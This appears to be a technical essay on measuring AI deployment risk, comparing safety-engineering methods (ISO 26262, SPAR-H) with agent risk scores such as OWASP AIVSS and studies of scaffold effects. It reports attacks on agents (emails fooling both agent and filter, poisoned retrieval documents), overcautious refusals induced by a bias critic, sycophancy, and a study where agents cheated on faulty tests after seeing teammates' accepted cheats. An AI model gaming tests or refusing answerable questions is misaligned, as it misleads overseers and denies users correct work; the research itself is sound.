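*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this multiplication to AI safety techniques. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in 10 billion, provided that their failures are independent and harm occurs only when all ten fail. If a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, the risk goes back up to 1%.

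A backup isn't necessarily independent of the system it backs up. Sakharov notes that several of the collider's monitoring systems measure different things but may rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. Using different technologies makes a common failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. A successful test of one sensor also doesn't show that the whole chain, including the final protective action, will work.

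AI systems have many common causes of failure. A company might use the same model to propose refunds and to check them, or give two different models the same forged receipt. The retailer could measure the overlap by sending 1,000 known bad refunds through both checks. If each check misses 100, it should expect about 10 joint misses if the failures are independent and about 18 if a tenth of them share a cause. The count of 10 would typically vary by about three through chance, so even 1,000 cases barely separate the two possibilities. After running this experiment, the retailer no longer needs the formula because it has tested the combined system directly.

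### Exposure and controllability in cars

Carmakers use an adaptation of IEC 61508 called ISO 26262. It handles the surroundings of a fault differently, by changing how strictly engineers must develop the part instead of adjusting a failure rate. For each hazard, analysts choose three ratings:

- *Severity*, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
- *Exposure*, from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. As a guide, E2 means less than 1% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%.
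- *Controllability*, from C1 to C3, is how easily the driver or others on the road can avoid the harm. C1 means that at least 99% of them can, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than that.

A hazard gets the strictest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), D, if it has the top rating for severity, exposure and difficulty of control. Each step down on any rating lowers the level by one, through C and B to A. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. A steering fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation is level D if few drivers could correct it, level C if 90% could, and level B if 99% could.

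Controllability is the closest thing in these standards to a modifier for human intervention, and it takes a lot of evidence to support. If 20 test drivers all cope with a fault, the true share of drivers who can cope might still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Supporting the 90% needed for C2 takes 29 drivers who all succeed, and supporting the 99% needed for C1 takes 299. Anyone crediting an AI system's reviewers with catching 99% of dangerous outputs would need as much evidence as for C1, and would also have to check whether people watch an AI as attentively in daily work as in a trial.

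The exposure rating also applies well to AI. The pre-election rise in Claude conversations about elections, from about 0.5% to more than 5% of the total, is a step from E2 to E3 on the ISO 26262 scale. That step would require stricter development of the election safeguards even if the unsafe rate per question stayed the same. The approach leaves the measured rate unchanged, so nobody can mistake a favorable setting for a better model. Like CVSS, though, it equates unrelated things, since one step of severity counts the same as one step of exposure.

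### Faults in the design

A valve that rusts shut fails at random, and engineers can measure how often this happens. Software doesn't wear out. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) explains that software failures are *systematic*, meaning that a design mistake causes them and they recur whenever the same conditions do. Two copies of a faulty program fail together, so the second adds no protection.

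Safety standards assign a safety integrity level to each function and require more rigorous specification, review, analysis and testing at higher levels, rather than asking developers to measure a random failure rate for software. ISO 26262 takes this approach, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how other standards fill its gaps. ISO 21448 covers cases where a car's complex sensors misjudge a situation even though nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components.

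Khlaaf doubts that prescribed methods can serve the same purpose for machine learning. Those methods depend on developers deciding what a system does when they design it, but the design of a learned model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn." Khlaaf also argues that developers can't quantify the failures of such models as they do those of control equipment.

That last argument seems too strong. A program with a systematic fault still fails on some share of the demands that reach it, and testers can estimate that share, as an unsafe rate does, by sampling demands. If a system handles *n* sampled cases without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 clean cases, and a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Testers can run that many trials on a chatbot, though not on a pressure vessel. The estimate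 holds only for cases like those in the sample, and a new model version or a new kind of customer requires new tests. Khlaaf also proposes that assessors define the conditions under which a system is meant to operate and assess its risks within them, which would make clear what a sample has to represent.

The standards bodies have so far described the problem of AI in safety functions more than they have solved it. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), covers AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. The German standards body DIN still lists Part 1 of TS 22440 as a project in its entry, *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on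 a committee draft of Part 3, which contains the worked examples, on April 11, 2026.

IEC 61508 is near a third edition. Voting on its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new text clarifies how AI fits into the scope, but it limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to outside guidance. It gives no number for how much credit a language model deserves as a protective layer.

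For now, a conventional safety function that guards the AI, such as the retailer's warehouse rule, is probably the easiest to defend. Engineers can inspect that rule with established methods and give it credit without knowing why the model failed.

After the initial hazard analysis, the third edition also leaves deliberate attacks to security standards. This matters a great deal for AI because a failure probability describes demands that nobody planned in order to make the layer fail. A customer who finds an email that fools both the agent and its filter can send it again, and the two layers will fail together nearly every time, whatever their average miss rates.

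### SPAR-H and human error

LOPA gives every operator much the same credit. Nuclear risk analysts wanted something finer, since an operator with two minutes and a misleading display is more likely to make a mistake than one with an hour and a good procedure. *SPAR-H*, a method for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts with a nominal error probability of 0.01 for working out what is happening ("diagnosis") and 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button. The analyst then multiplies it by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the quality of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and how the organization runs its work. For diagnosis, three of them are:

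| Condition | Better than normal | Normal | Worse than normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.1 (extra) | 1 | 10 (barely adequate) |
| Stress | none | 1 | 2 (high) or 5 (extreme) |
| Experience and training | 0.5 (high) | 1 | 10 (low) |

Barely adequate time and extreme stress together give a composite factor of 50, which raises the error probability from 0.01 to 0.5. Add poor training and the factor is 500, for an impossible probability of 5. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, give a correction for such cases. With *N* for the nominal probability and *F* for the composite factor,

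error probability = *NF* / [*N*(*F* − 1) + 1]

The denominator expands to 1 − *N* + *NF*, so this is the earlier formula for multiplying odds, with *N* as the base rate and *F* as the odds ratio. With a factor of 50, odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99, a probability of 0.34 rather than 0.5. With a factor of 500, the probability is 0.83.

Whaley and colleagues apply the correction when the plain product would exceed 1. Taken literally, this rule can lower the result when the composite factor gets worse. A factor of 80 needs no correction and gives 0.8, but a factor of 125 triggers the odds formula and gives 0.56. Using the odds formula at every value avoids this, giving 0.45 for 80 and 0.56 for 125. Anyone who builds an AI score with a cap or a correction should check that a system can't improve its score by getting worse.

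The odds formula doesn't justify the factors themselves. Boring and Blackman wrote a separate paper on where SPAR-H's multipliers came from because its main manual didn't explain them clearly. Researchers who adapted the method for the petroleum industry in 2014 proposed different conditions, levels and multipliers. If multipliers for trained reactor crews need revision for oil workers, copying them for staff who approve an AI agent's refunds isn't justified. How to combine the factors isn't settled either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for the combination rule in a newer method. Researchers have also compared the predictions of such methods with how real crews perform, which is a better test than agreement among experts.

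Some of the working rules do transfer. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice. A complicated task takes longer, so an analyst might penalize it for both complexity and lack of time when only one of them is causing the errors. Someone scoring an AI system could easily make the same mistake with "has tools" and "acts autonomously". When information about a condition is missing, SPAR-H uses the normal value, a factor of 1. CVSS 4.0 instead assumes the worst case for a blank security requirement, which seems safer when a company is asking permission to deploy a system.

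SPAR-H also has a rule for people who check each other's work. Whaley and colleagues consider dependence likely if the operator and the checker know and trust each other and the checker doesn't use a form. SPAR-H takes its levels of dependence from an older technique called THERP. Suppose a checker working independently misses 10% of errors. At moderate dependence, the chance that the checker misses an error the first person also missed is (1 + 6 × 0.1)/7, or 23%. At high dependence it is (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55%. If the first person also misses 10% of errors, both people miss 2.3% of errors at moderate dependence and 5.5% at high dependence, compared with 1% if they work independently.

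Finally, Whaley and colleagues question very small error probabilities. Men aged 40 to 50 die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an analyst who calculates an error probability below that has left out the chance that the operator dies. The one-in-10-billion risk with ten independent AI safety techniques is 10,000 times smaller than one in a million.

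## Existing scores that adjust AI risk for autonomy and tools

SPAR-H multiplies an error probability, which is meaningful even before it is adjusted. Most scores for AI agents start from ratings instead. The most developed of these scores is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Version 1.0 was expected during 2026 (*OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*, 2025), but 0.8 still appears to be the latest.

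AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage inside an agent. OWASP's example is a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, work out what matters and email it to a competitor. AIVSS therefore starts with the CVSS 4.0 score of a single flaw and adds to it according to what the agent can do. It can't take an unsafe rate, such as the retailer's 4%, as an input.

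The assessor rates the agent on ten factors:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only where little is at stake | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for questions and search | Plain language drives plans and tools |
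| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Patchy logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on new roles as it runs |
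| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known partners | Complex networks of agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can edit its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. The score is then

Uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody knows of one. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because an attack on an agent is often just text, which anybody can copy. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. It is 1 unless the assessor can show that the protections work, a cautious rule like the one in CVSS 4.0. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium,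 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

All ten factors have the same weight, so taking instructions in plain language counts as much as acting in live systems without approval.

### A refund agent under AIVSS

Suppose the retailer's agent now pays refunds without approval and can reach most of the company's systems. It rates 1 on the first seven factors, 0.5 on identity and on multi-agent work, and 0 on self-modification, for a sum of 8. Testers find a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 and write a working exploit. The uplift is 5 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 3.88, which is added to the CVSS score to give 8.9 after rounding.

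| Change | Factor sum | Threat multiplier | Mitigation factor | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.97 | 1 | 8.9 | High |
| Autonomy and tools from 1 to 0 | 6 | 0.97 | 1 | 7.9 | High |
| No known exploit | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.0 | High |
| Partial mitigation | 8 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 7.4 | High |
| Strong mitigation | 8 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 5.9 | Medium |

The agent in the second row needs approval for everything and has read-only tools, so it can't pay a refund. Yet the finding scores only one point lower and is still High. The factor sum would have to fall to 4 for the score to reach Medium. A careful assessor would probably lower the base as well, because OWASP wants the CVSS part to reflect what a hijacked agent can reach through its tools. But autonomy and tool access, the two factors most people would name first as making an agent dangerous, have little effect on the score by themselves.

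Rating the mitigations "strong" multiplies the score by 0.67. Since the score before mitigation can't exceed 10, a strongly mitigated finding can score at most 6.7, which is Medium, and a partially mitigated one at most 8.3, which is High. OWASP requires strong mitigations to be effective, validated and consistently enforceable, but it sets no failure rate. A filter that misses one attack in 10 and one that misses one in 10,000 could both be rated strong, although the second would count as 1,000 times better in layer of protection analysis.

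OWASP calls the 0.67 a provisional value set by consensus among the designers, and plans to calibrate it when organizations report how well their mitigations work. It sets a floor on the grounds that no mitigation can remove all the risk that an agent's unpredictable behavior adds. That is sensible, but the factor multiplies the whole score, including the part that comes from the flaw. In one of OWASP's cases, an attacker takes over an internet-facing agent and uses it to infect internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the AIVSS score is 9.9. Strong mitigation would lower the AIVSS score to 6.6, which is below the CVSS score that OWASP describes as the baseline floor.

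The uplift works poorly at both ends of the scale. It fills part of the gap between the base score and 10, so it adds little when the base is high. Moving autonomy from 0 to 1 adds 0.77 points to a flaw with a base of 2.1 but only 0.06 to one with a base of 9.4. At the low end, a harmless flaw can get a high score. CVSS 3.1 returns zero when a flaw does no damage, but AIVSS has no such rule, so a base of 0 with a factor sum of 8 scores 7.8, or High. Nobody would report a harmless flaw, but the same arithmetic underlies OWASP's advice that patching a minor flaw does little for the score unless the company also constrains the agent. Once a patch removes the flaw, the remaining score rates only the agent.

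### OWASP's ten cases

OWASP scores one scenario for each of ten agent risks, all with the 0.97 multiplier and no mitigation:

| Risk | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
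| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

According to OWASP, the adjustment can significantly change the order of findings, so it tells users to prioritize by AIVSS instead of CVSS. In these ten cases, the adjustment reverses the order of one pair, cascading failures and identity impersonation, and both end up Critical. It mostly raises the scores. The CVSS scores range from Low to Critical, while seven of the AIVSS scores are Critical and three are High. If an assessor rated the mitigations strong in every case, all ten would be Medium. In these cases, then, the choice among three mitigation ratings affects severity more than the ten factors and the flaw combined.

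The bottom row best supports the method. In it, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant toward giving inaccurate answers, which CVSS rates as a 2.1. Most of the risk plausibly comes from how the assistant works, including its long-term memory, and OWASP recommends limiting the agent over patching the flaw. In this case, the formula responds to small changes. Lowering autonomy from 0.5 to 0 reduces the score from 7.1 to 6.7, which moves it from High to Medium.

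The memory case shows how loosely the factors can be applied to retrieval. An employee plants false material in the documents that a public-relations agent searches. OWASP gives the agent a full point for self-modification because retrieval changes its knowledge. Under OWASP's own rubric, only agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, should get that point. Scoring self-modification as 0 would lower the total from 8.9 to 8.4, which is in the same band. But if the designers apply a factor this loosely in a published example, other assessors will too.

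In December 2025, OWASP also asked the project's contributors to rank the ten risks. It describes the result as an external validation signal, but the respondents had helped make the system, so the survey was not fully external. They ranked access control first, followed closely by critical systems and goal manipulation. Goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten worked cases, while cascading failures, which ranked near the bottom of the survey, score 9.4. This mismatch doesn't refute the formula, because a single scenario may not represent its whole category, but the survey gives the formula little support. The average rankings covered only 31% of the possible range. OWASP interprets this as a sign that the risks are closely linked, though it could equally mean that the respondents disagreed or couldn't distinguish between the risks.

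### Ordinal scores and OWASP's answer

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores, like CVSS scores, are ordinal. It tells users to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent and not to average scores across findings.

This advice is good, but the formula doesn't follow it. The formula divides the factor sum by ten to average ten ordinal ratings, then multiplies that average by the difference between 10 and the CVSS score, as if a one-point difference meant the same amount anywhere on the CVSS scale. If the inputs don't support this arithmetic, a warning about the output doesn't make the result valid.

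OWASP recommends reading the bands rather than the decimals and combining them with decision trees. It is developing a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a CERT/CC method, for the trees. In a decision tree, an assessor answers a series of questions, and each path ends in an action, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the next update. An online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, already works partly this way. Users mark each factor as present, none or unsure and are instructed to keep notes on why, and the tool sorts risks into priority levels. The "unsure" option is useful, and the AIVSS rubric lacks it.

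Bands help with false precision, but they can separate nearly identical scores while grouping scores that are further apart. For example, 6.9 and 7.0 fall in different bands, while 7.0 and 8.9 fall in the same one. A decision tree that uses the AIVSS band as an input would also carry over any errors in the AIVSS formula. Using whether a person approves each payment as a direct input instead would avoid those errors.

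### Adding, averaging or taking the maximum

Three other scores combine similar ratings in different ways. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted sum, and *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) uses a weighted average. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) bases its result on the highest rating alone.

| Score | Where the weights come from | Evidence offered |
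|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | Equal weights for factors; multipliers chosen by the designers | Ten worked cases and a survey of contributors |
| CORTEX | The designers' defaults, which users can change | A simulation using its own inputs |
| AURA | The user, with equal weights as one option | One sample case |
| TrustX ARC | No weights that affect the result | An illustrative example |

None of this evidence compares scores with what later went wrong in real deployments.

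CORTEX scores 29 kinds of AI vulnerability from 0 to 1. It rates likelihood and impact up to 5, multiplies them and divides by 25, giving a number *x*, and converts that into *U* = 1 − e^(−3*x*), a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. The score is

0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

where *C* is the sensitivity of the setting, *G* the level of regulation and governance, *T* technical exposure, *E* how widely people can reach the system, and *R* the risk left after safeguards, including human oversight. Muhammad and colleagues call the last five "modifiers", but they don't modify the risk in *U*. They are added to it.

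The default modifiers for a public chatbot add 0.438 to the score, so a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero scores 0.438 and the worst possible one scores 0.77. The defaults for facial recognition in public places add 0.595, which puts even a zero-likelihood vulnerability in the "moderate" tier. The worst possible vulnerability in a research model confined to a sandbox scores 0.69, which is also "moderate". If the modifiers multiplied *U*, as the name suggests, a zero-likelihood vulnerability would score zero.

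Human review has very little effect in CORTEX. For a general-purpose system, *R* normally runs from 0.4 with effective controls to 0.7 without them, and its weight is 0.15, so the weighted values for the best and worst safeguards differ by 0.045. AIVSS reduces the score by a third for strong mitigation. Neither CORTEX nor AIVSS measured any reviewers to set these numbers.

CORTEX bases likelihood on more than 1,200 reports in the AI Incident Database, but it ranks vulnerabilities by the number of reported incidents without accounting for how often the systems ran. Interfaces that make users trust an AI too much had two recorded incidents and got a likelihood of zero. This problem seems more likely to be underreported than rare.

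To test the scores, Muhammad and colleagues varied the inputs slightly at random, 1,000 times for each of ten vulnerabilities. The highest-scoring vulnerability, discriminatory outcomes, had a score of 0.770 and a simulated median of 0.769. This confirms that small changes in the inputs make small changes in a weighted sum, which the formula guarantees. Their commentary also reports that lowering *R* from 0.60 to 0.55 raised a score by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the formula this change lowers the score by 0.0075. They acknowledge that incidents go unreported, that impact ratings depend on expert judgment, and that a single number for all safeguards is crude.

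AURA assesses individual actions, if necessary while the agent is running. A language model rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility, in each context that applies, and people can correct the ratings. The result is

100 × (sum of weight × rating) / (sum of weights)

Users choose the weights. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as an example, 50% for universal dimensions, 40% for industry-specific ones and 10% for action-specific ones. In their sample thresholds, an action scoring below 30 goes ahead automatically, one scoring between 30 and 60 gets some mitigation, and one scoring above 60 goes to a person.

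AURA's sample case is a web agent about to submit a sign-up form containing personal data to an untrusted site. The action rates 0.80 on consent, 0.72 on autonomy and 0.55 on reversibility, but the average over all dimensions is 58, just below the threshold for referring the decision to a person. The agent instead confirms the email address with the user and verifies the user's identity. This outcome is reasonable, but irrelevant dimensions can dilute the average. If the five dimensions in the case had equal weights, adding five irrelevant ones rated zero would halve the score to 29, and the agent would submit the form automatically. This could happen by accident because AURA lets a language model propose dimensions as it runs. As partial protection, AURA also reports how unevenly the risk is spread, and users can write rules that override the average.

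AURA treats retrieval grounding as a mitigation, for example adding a company policy to the prompt when the data is sensitive, but gives no figure for how much this helps. It can also relax human review over time. If a user keeps approving sign-ups after a notification, the system can let later low-risk ones proceed without asking. This would work against a retailer whose inattentive staff approve everything without reading, because their approvals would train the system to stop asking.

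TrustX ARC avoids the averaging problem. Assessors rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, which Liu and colleagues drew from existing governance frameworks, and separately choose one of five autonomy levels. Any single 3, or the highest autonomy level, makes the agent high risk. Otherwise, the agent is medium risk if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low risk if every rating is 1.

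ARC in effect uses the maximum rating, because the average that is supposed to separate low from medium never changes the result. An agent with all 1s has an average of exactly 1, and an agent with any 2 is already at least medium.

Taking the maximum is cautious, since low ratings can't offset a high one, but it is also coarse. One dimension gives a 3 to anything "enterprise-wide or public-facing", so the retailer's original chat assistant, which could only talk, is already high risk. Giving it the power to pay refunds doesn't change its tier, and neither does requiring staff approval. This may be fine for a company deciding which projects need a thorough review, but the retailer can't use it to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient.

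### Counting one fact twice

If the retailer brings back staff approval for every action by the agent that scored 8.9 on AIVSS, the autonomy factor falls from 1 to 0 because a person now co-signs the agent's actions. Approval is also a protection, so it could lower the score again through the mitigation factor, where the assessor isn't required to leave out controls that have already lowered another rating.

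| How the assessor enters staff approval | Factor sum | Mitigation factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 1 | 8.9 |
| As low autonomy | 7 | 1 | 8.4 |
| As strong mitigation | 8 | 0.67 | 5.9 |
| As both | 7 | 0.67 | 5.6 |

Counting the approval twice gives the retailer too much credit. The gap between the second and third rows is a bigger problem, because two honest assessors could each count the approval once and still report 8.4 and 5.9 for the same agent.

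Guardrails can also be counted twice, since they can halve the non-determinism rating and count as mitigation. Tool access can raise the score twice, first through the CVSS base, which reflects the damage a hijacked agent could do to connected systems, and then through the tools factor. OWASP's untraceability case counts missing logs both as the flaw and as an amplifier, giving the agent a full point for opacity. Without that point, the score would be 7.8 instead of 8.3.

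In CORTEX, a medical use raises the sensitivity rating because it involves patients and the exposure rating because healthcare is a critical field. A high-risk classification under the EU's AI Act raises both the sensitivity and governance ratings. Before anyone has looked at how either system fails, the default modifiers come to 0.563 for a diagnostic assistant and 0.438 for a chatbot. Some of that difference is surely justified, but the formula gives no way to tell how much comes from counting the same fact several times.

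Averaging can also count the same factor twice. If AURA's language model proposed a sixth dimension that repeated "consent" under another name, with the same 0.80 rating and equal weights, the sign-up form's score would rise from 58 to 62 and the decision would go to a person. ARC includes autonomy twice, as a dimension and as a level, but when the two ratings agree, the duplicate doesn't change the maximum.

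Assessors can check for double counting by changing one fact about the deployment and seeing how many inputs change. If removing staff approval changes two inputs, they should decide in advance which one will account for it and record the choice. OWASP makes recording the inputs optional for an ordinary AIVSS report, although its machine-readable format requires them. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the assessor counted staff approval once or twice in a score of 5.6.

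The retailer would still have to decide how much credit its approval step deserves. It knows that staff stop three out of four bad refunds, but none of the four systems has a rule for turning that 75% into a rating.

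## Measuring the effect of scaffolds and tool access

A team can measure the effect of a scaffold or tool by running the same model on the same cases with and without it, keeping everything else fixed. If the team can do this, it doesn't need a rating for the component.

Suppose the retailer gives its original chat assistant a tool for looking up orders and repeats the 1,000 test cases. Unsafe responses rise from 40 to 60:

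| | Safe with the tool | Unsafe with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe without the tool | 925 | 35 | 960 |
| Unsafe without the tool | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The tool fixed 15 failures and caused 35 new ones, so the unsafe rate rose by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.4. If the retailer had used a fresh set of 1,000 cases for the second run, the interval would have been wider, at 0.1 to 3.9, because one set might happen to be harder than the other.

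The odds of an unsafe response rose from 40/960 to 60/940, an odds ratio of 1.53. Used as a modifier, 1.53 correctly raises the 4% rate to 6%. Software for matched pairs often reports a different odds ratio, the number of new failures divided by the number of fixed ones, which here is 35/15, or 2.33. That ratio describes how the odds change for an individual case, and applying it to the overall rate would wrongly give 8.9%. Anyone who uses a published odds ratio needs to know which kind it is.

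Models can also answer the same question differently from run to run, so some of those 50 verdicts might have changed without the tool. Running the unchanged assistant twice gives a rough estimate of how many would have.

### Six models under three scaffolds

Gringras made this comparison for six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, using 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, *sycophancy* (agreeing with whatever the user seems to think) and judgment about which requests to refuse. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored responses. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

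- *ReAct* is a loop in which the model reasons, may call a tool, reads the result and continues, here for up to five rounds.
- The *critic* scaffold has a second copy of the model look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or wrong answers. The first copy may then revise its answer once.
- *Map-reduce* splits the question into sub-questions, has separate "worker" calls answer them, and combines their answers in a final call.

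| Condition | Safe responses | Change in points | Odds ratio for a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | 0.96 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | 0.95 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | 0.64 |

(The changes were calculated from unrounded rates.) The effects of ReAct and the critic fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce produced one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

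Even the 0.64 can't be applied directly to a pooled rate. The raw rates in the table give an odds ratio of 0.69. Gringras's regression compares responses within each model and benchmark, which moves the ratio further from 1, much as matching did in the retailer's example. Applying 0.64 to the pooled unsafe rate of 24.1% gives a predicted rate of 33.2% under map-reduce, but the measured rate was 31.4%.

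### Why map-reduce scored so badly

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. When map-reduce split up a question, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras logged 150 splits, and the original question visibly contained options in 75 of them. Options reached the first worker in none of 150 calls, the second in 3 of 148 and the third in 5 of 125. The workers were therefore answering open-ended questions, and the final call, which did have the options, had to turn their answers into a choice.

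Gringras then repeated 200 items on five models with the options added to every worker's prompt. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 40% to 66% for GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and none of it for Llama 4. Missing options therefore explain much of the drop for some models, though the added text could have helped in other ways.

A retailer whose customers write in their own words has no answer options to lose, so copying the map-reduce modifier would penalize it for a problem in how the scaffold handled the test. The size of the drop also depends on the details of the scaffold. In a small trial with LangChain, a widely used agent framework, the workers also saw the original question, and accuracy on 50 bias items fell by 4 points. With Gringras's own map-reduce, the same model's accuracy on those items fell by 28 points.

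This discovery led Gringras to ask 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on misconceptions and 19.6 on sycophancy, but lowered accuracy on general exam questions by 9.2 points. The model with the best sycophancy score was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 in free text. If a team compares a multiple-choice base test with an agent that answers in sentences, its scaffold modifier will include this format effect.

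Changing the scoring method can similarly distort results. Gringras used a second model to judge refusals and also tried a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Relying on that program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Both runs in a paired comparison need the same scorer, and it has to work equally well on an agent's longer, messier output.

### What the pooled figures hide

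The critic had a large effect on some bias items that its −0.8 doesn't show. These items describe two people and ask which of them did something, and in half of them the passage doesn't contain the answer. The critic raised accuracy on these unanswerable items from 96.8% to 98.6%, but cut it from 84.9% to 67.9% on the answerable ones. Reviewing a model for bias apparently makes it less likely to name either person, even when the passage contains the answer. This would be a serious fault in a customer-service assistant that has to say which of two orders arrived late.

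The wording of the review instructions probably matters more than whether there is a review. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and made the instructions to check for bias more aggressive. Compared with direct answers, the most aggressive version lowered scores on the bias test by 22 points for Mistral Large 2 and by only 2.3 points for Opus 4.6. A single score adjustment for having a critic would have to cover both results.

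The clearest interaction between scaffold and model appeared on sycophancy under map-reduce:

| Model | Not sycophantic, direct | Not sycophantic, map-reduce | Change in points | Odds ratio for a sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 2.02 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 0.29 |
| Five models pooled | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 | 0.98 |

A company that relied on the pooled 0.98 would conclude that map-reduce makes no difference to sycophancy, which is wrong for both of these models. Gringras offers a possible reason. When Opus split up a question, it mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of cases, compared with a quarter for Llama. Sycophantic answers were more common after such mentions. But this pattern was found by exploring the data afterwards and doesn't establish the cause. Llama also had far more room to improve.

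*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, found a milder version of this pattern with banking conduct rules. Across four models and five scaffolds, the pooled share of correct cases ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. But qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). The scaffold had a statistically clear effect on two of the four models. The evidence that this effect differs between models was only suggestive (p = 0.07), with 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold.

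Gringras's small ReAct effect also provides little evidence about tool access as the retailer would mean it. The model had no external tools or retrieval, only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of its own prompt, and it called a tool in about a quarter of its responses. The four benchmarks are also proxies, and none measures whether an agent would pay a fraudulent claim. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although map-reduce still lowers scores by 5.6 points when the analysis leaves Opus out.

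### When agents see one another's work

Gringras added a second agent as a critic, which barely changed the pooled score. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, connected agents differently and found one of the largest reported scaffold effects. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade. Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

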